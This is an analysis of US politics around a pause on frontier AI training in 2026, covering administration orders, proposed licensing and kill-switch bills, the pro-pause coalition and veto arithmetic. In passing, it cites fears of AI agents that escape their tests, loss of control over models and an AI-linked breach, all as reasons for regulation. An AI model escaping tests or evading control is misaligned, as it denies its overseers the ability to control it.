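The administration has already forced one company to withdraw its best models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use them, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The order was the first use of a power in a 2018 export control law, and some experts doubted that the law covers models accessed over the internet.

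By June 30 the department had lifted the restrictions, though Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organizations, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. These interventions restricted access to finished models but did not stop the training of new ones. They also let Trump argue that he needs no new law.

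Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, is fairly narrow. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The test decides whether a model falls under the voluntary 30-day review. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria cover too few models.

After the White House accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group asked the science council that Sacks co-chairs to study three areas of risk, including the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In November it discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. Trump had earlier called the danger a hoax, but his administration was now planning for AI agents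 that escape their tests.

On December 3 the task force and the six signatories of the accord agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. A company could meet all of these deadlines without delaying any training runs. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

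In September, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The task force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in February 2027. Clayton has said the task force will consider what Congress could do, and he cited finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. A law that followed that example would require AI companies to measure and limit their risks while allowing them to continue training models.

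## The case that Congress could enact a pause

People who think a pause could pass expect more shifts like the Trump administration's move toward safety standards. They argue that Congress's record before the summer of 2026 is a poor guide to the next two years, because the summer's incidents quickly changed what politicians and AI companies were willing to say. If opposition to a slowdown is as weak as they believe, it could collapse suddenly.

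### How positions moved in 2026

In March, Sanders wanted to stop the construction of data centers but had no bill to stop training. In early June, a coordinated slowdown was still a contingency plan. Anthropic asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for one in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

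After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, politicians moved faster. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their lapses, and he later complained that executives had not answered most of his questions, according to Common Dreams. On August 10, Sanders wrote to the AI companies, citing the loss of control over models and researchers' use of AI to create new viruses, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). Less than four weeks later, he and Casar announced a bill that would force the companies to pause AI development.

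Other Democrats took tougher positions too. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote on September 12 that OpenAI should withdraw Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, hurried to publish AI plans, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported.

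This is good evidence that Democrats changed their minds about whether AI is urgent, but weaker evidence that they are moving toward a pause. Van Hollen's demand concerned one released model, Moore proposed regulation, and Newsom sped up a state law on independent oversight. A presidential primary could push candidates further, since each will want to stand out on an issue voters care about. So far, though, only the party's left wing has backed a halt.

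### The coalition for a pause

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies build stronger models when their leaders admit that they may be losing control of the ones they have. Roll Call reported that he has compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. In the first week of December, he told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency.

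Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organized bloc of left-wing Democrats, which gives the bill a group of likely initial supporters. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he argued that the United States should restrict its own companies first to show other countries that it was serious about negotiating an agreement. He also thinks American rules would slow China directly, since Chinese developers train their models on American ones. He disagrees with the bill's critics, who usually treat a domestic pause as a concession to China.

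Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, supports the Sanders-Casar bill but is mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement. On September 28 he announced his own bill, which would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, at least until the government had safeguards in place. The bill would also create a new agency, put independent auditors inside every frontier lab, and make it a crime to disable a model's safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

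Khanna's ban may be easier to pass than a pause because it might not stop anything at first. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reported that he told NBC the technology he wants to ban does not exist yet. Amodei says that self-improvement is already beginning across the industry, but the two probably mean different things by "self-improvement". Khanna describes AI that trains itself without people, while Amodei also includes AI that does a growing share of the work for human researchers. A ban that matched Khanna's description would not stop today's training runs.

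Outside Congress, Irreplaceable has gathered groups that do not normally work on AI safety. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners for a national walkout on October 20, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Food & Water Watch. Irreplaceable appeals to these groups with concerns about jobs, the climate and surveillance as well as the risk of extinction. People with different concerns can all support a halt, though they might disagree about the rules that should follow it.

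Support on the right is thinner than it first appears. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reported that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who co-founded Blaze Media, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Trump, also signed. On September 15, 2026, Bannon followed Sanders onto the stage at a Washington conference that the Future of Life Institute organized.

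But Bannon told NPR that he wants to slow American AI development, not halt it (*Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI*, 2026). He also wants to cut China off from American technology to give the United States time to set up a regulator, perhaps one like the old Atomic Energy Commission. Sanders wants a treaty with China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, described this split as a limit of the alliance. According to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026), Beck's first priority in August was to keep China from controlling AI, and his second was for towns to bargain hard with companies that want to build data centers.

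Bannon and Beck can still help a pause by making it safer for Republican members to criticize the AI industry. A similar alliance has already beaten Trump's allies in Congress. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how opposition then grew quickly among left-wing Democrats, unions, religious conservatives and Republican governors. Bannon and others pressed Senator Marsha Blackburn's office to reject a five-year compromise, which fell apart. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

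That vote came within weeks of the provision passing the House, so alliances on AI can change fast. But the coalition only had to agree to oppose the provision. To pass a pause, Sanders and any Republicans who join him would have to agree on the text of a bill, including its terms on China.

### Why a pause might be easier to write

A full regulatory code for AI would have to settle which dangers to test for, what counts as passing, who may run the tests, and who pays when a model causes harm. Congress has not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws. A simple pause could postpone all of these decisions. It would need a definition of the models it covers, an end date or condition, a penalty, and someone to enforce it.

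Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's executive director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation. That time matters more if AI development is speeding up. If a committee spends 18 months on a bill, the models it studied at the start may be several generations old by the end. If training stopped, the committee would at least be writing rules for models that already existed.

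A pause would also change who benefits from delay. Companies can currently keep training if Congress does nothing, so those that dislike regulation only have to block bills. Under a pause that lasted until rules were in place, companies could not resume training until Congress and the regulator finished the rules, so they would have a strong reason to help. This is probably the best practical argument for pausing first and regulating later, but it also gives companies a good reason to fight a pause much harder than they would fight an audit requirement.

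The simplicity may also help outside Congress. In The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, the journalist Garrison Lovely credits the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign with a demand that people could understand without technical training. He used to recommend that governments build a "pause button" for later use, but in Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, he calls that inadequate and says its main appeal was that nobody could object to it.

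The Sanders-Casar bill gives up much of this advantage because its department, licensing system and permanent ban each give members another reason to vote no. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A bill of a few pages that stopped the largest training runs for six months would test the argument better, though its sponsors would still have to answer the objection about China.

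### How a stable policy can change suddenly

The prediction that resistance will give way suddenly has some support in political science. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most policies barely change for long periods and then change a great deal in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

In their account, a small group of officials, committees and businesses often controls a policy because most people see the subject as technical and the results as good. The group begins to lose control when critics persuade the public to see the subject, for instance, as a danger instead of a source of progress. News coverage turns negative, and politicians who had ignored the subject see something to gain from it. Other committees, courts and state governments then claim a role, which brings in more critics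 and more coverage. Each step makes the next one more likely, so change can speed up after years when nothing seemed to happen.

Their main example was civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress both promoted the industry, with little opposition. By the late 1970s Congress had abolished both bodies, critics were challenging reactors in the courts and before state regulators, and utilities had stopped ordering new ones. Orders did not resume for about three decades. AI policy in 2026 resembles the early part of this history. A few companies and a friendly White House have largely set the policy, the public image of AI has worsened, and committee leaders are competing for control of it.

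But Congress never banned new reactors. Construction slowed mainly because of rising costs, weaker growth in electricity demand and stricter safety rules. So even if AI followed the same course, it might face lawsuits, state laws and expensive safety requirements without a federal pause.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, explains why the timing can be abrupt. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government about health and transportation policy. He found that an idea has its best chance when officials recognize a problem, a worked-out proposal is available, and the political mood or the people in office have changed. This policy window, as he called it, usually closes soon, so advocates need a proposal ready before it opens.

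Supporters of a pause can claim to have all of these. The Hugging Face breach supplied the problem, Sanders and Casar have a written bill, and the midterms changed who runs Congress. However, Kingdon studied how subjects and proposals come to be taken seriously, which happens well before a law passes. He also found that proposals are more likely to survive if specialists think they are workable and they fit the values of the people who must approve them. The same policy window is open for audits and off switches, which have more sponsors in both parties.

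These theories are much better at explaining a sudden change afterward than at predicting one. Jones and Baumgartner later found that most yearly changes in spending across many federal programs were tiny, but very large ones were more common than a bell curve would predict. Congress's limited action so far therefore doesn't show that a pause is impossible. But the spending data can't be used to predict which policy will change next, or in what year. Jones and Baumgartner also found that institutions with more obstacles to action go longer without changing policy and then make larger changes. A filibuster and a veto could make an eventual AI law more drastic, but could also delay it past 2028.

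The most encouraging precedent for a pause is the fight over sanctions on South Africa. In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan headed off a sanctions bill by ordering weaker measures himself. A year later Congress passed a tougher bill, Reagan vetoed it, and both chambers overrode him. The Senate vote was 78 to 21, with 31 Republicans voting to override. Trump's accord with the AI companies could similarly delay legislation for a year without satisfying its supporters. But the sanctions cost most Americans very little, and campaigners had been working for them since the early 1970s. A halt to frontier AI development would hit one of the largest industries in the country, and the campaign for it in Congress is less than a year old.

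### Do the companies want a pause?

Advocates often quote AI executives, though executives who want slower progress do not necessarily want a halt. Irreplaceable puts Amodei's call to slow down on the page where it asks people to demand a freeze, but he has said plainly that he does not want one. Altman, who backed Amodei's essay, said OpenAI had been discussing the same idea for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. Both men could get what they asked for without their companies stopping training.

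Amodei hopes slowing down would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and the Sanders-Casar pause might last about as long. He wants to use that time to study current models and make them safer. Much of this work involves retraining models to see how their behavior changes, but the bill would forbid companies from modifying or fine-tuning the models it covers. Researchers could still examine those models and experiment on smaller ones, but Amodei would lose some of the research he wants the time for. An exception for safety research would allow more of this work, although a company could abuse it.

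The employees' open letter in July also stopped short of calling for a pause, since it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was one reason so many people could sign it, along with its use of "pace" instead of the "pause" or "shutdown" of earlier appeals.

The employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill went further. The Los Angeles Times named two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Both statements are about superintelligence, so they support the permanent ban more clearly than the temporary pause. Khanna says many engineers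 and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic support him too, though he acknowledges some executives do not.

The advocates' best answer is that executives can help a pause pass without wanting one. Their warnings make it harder for members of Congress to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Executives also say that competition keeps them from slowing down alone, and a law that stopped every American company at once would remove at least the domestic part of that problem. Casar calls voluntary slowdowns a "pinky promise" that companies can revoke. These arguments support a binding law, but companies that accept one will probably lobby for a version that lets them keep working, and Amodei has since published his own principles for legislation.

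### What the advocates expect

Sanders, Casar, Ansari and Khanna have explained why they want limits on AI development, but none of them has given a probability or a date for enacting a pause. When NPR asked Casar in September whether his colleagues supported the bill, he said he had found "incredible support" but gave no names or numbers. Curi reported that he told the conference in Washington that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections". That prediction covers AI protections in general, so a law on audits could fulfill it without a pause.

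The sponsors also have not explained how they would override a veto. Casar said that Congress should act even if Trump disagrees. Sanders has urged Trump to follow the example of Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. That appeal might lead to a pause if Trump changed his mind.

Some people who expect a sudden halt do not expect Congress to order it. Beck said in May that a senior technology industry contact believed governments would eventually tell companies to stop (Blaze Media, *Glenn Beck*, 2026). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, expect a deadly AI incident to push Trump into negotiating directly with Xi. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he considers a formal treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

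Aroneanu comes closest to predicting a collapse in Congress. He said in December that even people who want unrestrained AI development recognize that their position is untenable, and that once it breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". He did not say when, but his group, Irreplaceable, has a timetable in *Our Plan*. The group would build a coalition in 2027, press candidates to endorse a slowdown in 2028, and push a new president and Congress in 2029 to act within a hundred days, with binding rules in force by January 1, 2030. The plan does not mention a freeze, so the group may have become more ambitious since writing it. But on that schedule, the 120th Congress would end before the main push for legislation began.

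## The case that Congress will regulate AI without pausing it

Congress could pass a strict AI law and still let frontier training continue. People who expect this outcome think alarm about AI in 2026 will lead to audits, licenses and powers to halt a dangerous model. These measures have sponsors in both parties, and the largest AI companies accept some of them.

The bills have also become tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals for frontier AI as of December 4, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One is a revised version of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy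 of Utah.

### Why regulation has more support

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, but a pause has no comparable Republican sponsor.

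Sponsors have also removed one obstacle for Democrats, since none of the three current proposals would override stronger state AI laws. But that may have reduced Republican support. Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. The three proposals have only one Republican backer among them, for the SAFE AI Act.

Congress has been slow even with popular measures. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Stan (2026) then described a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. This was apparently the bill that John Thune was still negotiating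 later that month. In the House, the Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

Trump could veto AI regulation, just as he could veto a pause. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, judged that Congress did not yet have the votes to override Trump on AI rules and expected California to act first. But Trump has less reason to veto a licensing law than a pause. Hashim and colleagues argue that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize his administration's existing practice of deciding who may use a new model.

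### How the bills would stop a model

The bills differ most in what has to happen before a company must stop. The table draws on the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. It also includes the bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in 2025.

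| Bill | Who decides | What stops a model | How long | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce secretary | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | On enactment |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Lack of approval to release it | Until approval | No date reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger or an emergency | No limit reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
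| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" | No limit reported | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The developer's refusal to take part in federal testing | Until the developer complies | Program due 90 days after enactment |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon. If the commerce secretary preliminarily determines that such a risk is present or impending, he can suspend a company's development, release or internal use of the model. He must first give the company a chance to fix the problem, unless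 the danger is too imminent to allow that.

The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to rule on the request. To extend the suspension beyond 45 days, he must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court could overturn a final order, but a lawsuit would not automatically put the order on hold. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring ten years in prison.

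A suspension could last at most 135 days without a renewal, so stopping one model for six months would take a provisional order, a final order and at least one renewal. To halt the whole industry, the secretary would have to justify orders against every developer, and a general belief that AI was advancing too fast would not be enough.

The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer improvise under another law, as Howard Lutnick did in June when he used export controls against Anthropic, though his stated reason was foreign military use, which might fall outside the clause. A later Congress could still enact a pause. Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so companies that learn to build dangerous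 models with less computing power could escape the law.

Trahan's revision keeps the basic structure of outside verification and government power to block models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

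The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others, but the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership as caucus chair. Even if it passes, the government could stop only particular systems, and only after something had gone wrong.

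The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to join a federal testing program and hand over information such as code and model weights on request. Developers that refused could not release an advanced model, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But a company whose model did badly in the tests could still release it unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The Energy Department would have to recommend such rules within about a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

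Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would make a company wait until the regulator approves a release, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it go ahead unless the secretary intervenes. This makes the MONITOR Act the best test of whether ordinary licensing could turn into a pause. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress should require every company to accept independent monitors.

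The draft **SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, so it could catch some dangers that release rules miss. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs described the bill's emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

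The draft would give its most unusual power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. If CAISI set the permitted growth at zero, companies would have to stop building more capable models. That comes closer to a pause than anything in the other bills, but the draft would leave the decision to CAISI.

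Any limits on growth under the draft would also probably take effect after 2028. If Congress enacted the draft on July 1, 2027, a measure with an 18-month delay would start on January 1, 2029. Limits could apply sooner only if the bill became law in the first half of 2027 or Congress shortened the delay.

### Amodei's alternative to a pause

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for a law that would slow frontier AI without stopping it. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also require every frontier company to accept the outside evaluators he proposed in September and give them access similar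 to an employee's.

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait would not pause frontier development, because engineers could still train the next model with the help of older ones.

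His last principle could have a larger effect. Under it, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds. If the agency set one just above today's best models and found nobody's safety measures adequate, all the leading companies would have to stop at about the same level. Like the growth limits in the SAFE AI draft, the thresholds could therefore be used to halt development.

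Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His claim about safety matters most, because neither building powerful AI before authoritarian states do nor the hoped-for medical advances would justify building a system that its developers could not control.

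Critics dispute that assumption. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei has to believe careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a law holding every company to them would not be enough. Greg Casar responded to Amodei by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

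Anthropic delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a major training run and survive, which weakens the claim that any stop is infeasible. But it is poor evidence about a mandatory year-long halt, because Anthropic chose the timing and did not have to stop its other work.

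Anthropic's lobbying also looked weaker than its public principles. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that under the draft the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would have owed no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the bill would have overridden state frontier AI laws.

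After the criticism, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the language on state laws. Amodei goes further in his November essay, asking for licensed testers, regulators who can block models, and a federal law that lets states require more. He may have changed his position, or the company may ask for less in private than he does in public. The amendments that Anthropic supports in 2027 will be better evidence of the company's position than either document.

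### Could licensing stop new models for six months?

Suppose Congress enacted a law like the MONITOR Act and five companies, roughly the number of frontier labs according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), each applied to release two models over the next six months. The regulator would have to reject or leave pending all ten applications to keep every new model off the market. Even if it judged each model independently and had a 50% chance of rejecting each one, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting all ten.

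A six-month gap would therefore need a cause that affected every application at once, such as a shortage of staff. The institute warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed agency could hold up every release if companies had to wait for its answer, but it would hardly slow them if the law let them go ahead when it missed a deadline.

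The law's timetable could also create the gap. The MONITOR Act relies on independent organizations to verify models, and the government would first have to license those organizations. The July FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days just to write the rules for such organizations. If approval became mandatory on the day of enactment and the rules took that long, nobody could approve a model for about six months. Congress would normally avoid this by delaying the approval requirement.

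The regulator might also freeze approvals after a serious accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses while it reconsidered its safety rules. It granted the next one, for low-power testing, in February 1980. Most existing reactors kept running. But the commission was an independent agency, while the Commerce Department answers to the president. Trump's appointees would be under pressure to approve at least one model, and one approval would end the freeze.

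None of these cases would count as a pause on frontier AI, because companies could keep training models and using them internally. They would have to pay for new models without being able to sell them, and investors might become less willing to fund the next training run. But the company with the best unreleased model could use it to build a better one, so recursive self-improvement could continue out of public view.

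A law requiring companies to get approval before training could count as a pause. If the requirement took effect immediately but nobody could grant approval for six months, the law would automatically stop new training runs. If it also covered runs already under way, it would count as a pause even if Congress called it a licensing law. It would not count if the regulator could approve applications from the first day but rejected them all, because the halt would depend on officials' decisions.

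A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, raises a similar possibility. It would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get approval to operate from Congress itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If existing companies had no grace period, Congress could halt them all by not acting. But Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define what counts as an AI company.

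### Would regulation replace a pause or prepare for one?

A regulatory law could satisfy much of the demand for a pause. Members who want to show voters they have acted could point to it, and those with doubts about a pause could say the new regulator needed time to work. Committees would turn to overseeing the agency. Hashim feared that Anthropic's leaked draft would prevent stronger rules in this way while the risks kept growing.

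A weak law can last for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict dangerous chemicals, but required it to choose the least burdensome way of doing so. The agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not met that requirement. Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016. An AI law might similarly let officials halt a model but require so much proof that they could rarely do it.

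A licensing law would not satisfy the main supporters of a pause. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. To pass a pause, however, he and Casar need votes from members who are worried about AI but not committed to stopping it. A licensing law would probably satisfy many of those members, at least until the next serious incident.

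Regulation could also make a later pause easier. Evaluators inside the companies would learn which training runs were under way and how to tell when one had stopped. The regulator would have staff, reporting rules and definitions that companies had already challenged in court. Congress could then write a short bill ordering the existing agency to suspend all frontier training, instead of creating a new department as the Sanders-Casar bill does. A president who wanted a pause might not need Congress if the agency already had the SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth.

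This preparation would mostly be useful after 2028. Until then, a new agency would have to hire staff and write its rules while officials who oppose a halt were still in charge.

Supporters of a pause do have one opening before then, the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI draft. They could argue that companies should not train stronger models while the government is still preparing to test them, and offer an amendment that stops frontier training until the rules take effect. The amendment would count as a pause if the stop took effect automatically. But it would also give Trump a much stronger reason to veto the bill and might drive away Maloy, so members who mainly wanted the regulations would have good reason to vote against the amendment.

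If Trump signed one of these bills in 2027, the new law would probably reduce the chance of a pause before the end of 2028. It would remove much of the pressure to go further, and Congress would have little time left to return to the subject. Trump's signature would also show that he was willing to accept binding rules on AI companies, which should make a pause a little more likely, but this effect would probably be smaller.

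## The votes a pause needs and who could supply them

From January, House Democrats can pass a pause without Republican votes, but enacting one would require Republican support. Even if every Democrat voted for it, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. The Sanders-Casar bill has no known Republican supporter.

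### The arithmetic

The House has 435 members, so 218 votes pass a bill when everyone votes. Democrats hold at least 259 seats, so they can pass a bill on their own even if 41 of their members vote against it. Republicans hold 173, and three races were still open on December 1. According to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), one was in a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and the other two were headed to runoffs in Louisiana on December 12.

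Overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if all 435 members vote. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 31 Republicans if Democrats end up with 259 seats, 30 if their Minnesota lead holds, and 28 if they win all three undecided races.

Democrats have 56 Senate seats. If all of them voted for a pause, they would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required for cloture. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes if all senators vote, so they would need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the 44 in the Senate.

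Each Democrat who votes no has to be replaced by one more Republican who votes yes. The table shows how quickly the number of Republicans needed grows, assuming that Democrats hold 259 House seats and that every member votes.

| Democrats in favor | House Republicans needed to pass it | Senate Republicans needed for cloture | House Republicans needed to override | Senate Republicans needed to override |
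|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (259 and 56) | 0 | 4 | 31 | 11 |
| About 90% (233 and 50) | 0 | 10 | 57 | 17 |
| About 80% (207 and 45) | 11 | 15 | 83 | 22 |
| About 70% (181 and 39) | 37 | 21 | 109 | 28 |

If only 70% of Democrats supported a pause, overriding a veto would need more than 60% of the Republicans in each chamber. Even 70% looks optimistic. Greg Casar's Progressive Caucus had nearly 100 members in the outgoing House, and not all of them have endorsed his bill. Many of the Democrats who work hardest on AI, such as Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu and Adam Schiff, have focused on bills that would let training continue.

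Absences can make an override a little easier, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the members who vote, not two-thirds of all members. If three Republican senators stayed away, 65 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of 11. A senator who didn't want to vote against Trump or for AI companies could help by staying away. Absences don't help with cloture, which takes 60 votes however many senators attend.

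### Why ending the filibuster would not be enough

A simple majority of senators can change how the Senate applies its own rules, and both parties have done so to confirm nominees more easily. In 2027, Democrats could do the same for legislation. They could then pass a pause with 51 votes, even if five of their own senators voted against it. If a sixth did too, the vote would be tied, and JD Vance would break the tie against the pause.

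Changing the Senate's rules would not affect the president's veto, which comes from the Constitution. A bill with the 67 votes needed for an override also has more than the 60 needed for cloture, so the filibuster adds no difficulty if Trump is determined to veto. It matters mainly if he is willing to accept a pause, and in that case four Republican senators should be fairly easy to find, since many would follow him.

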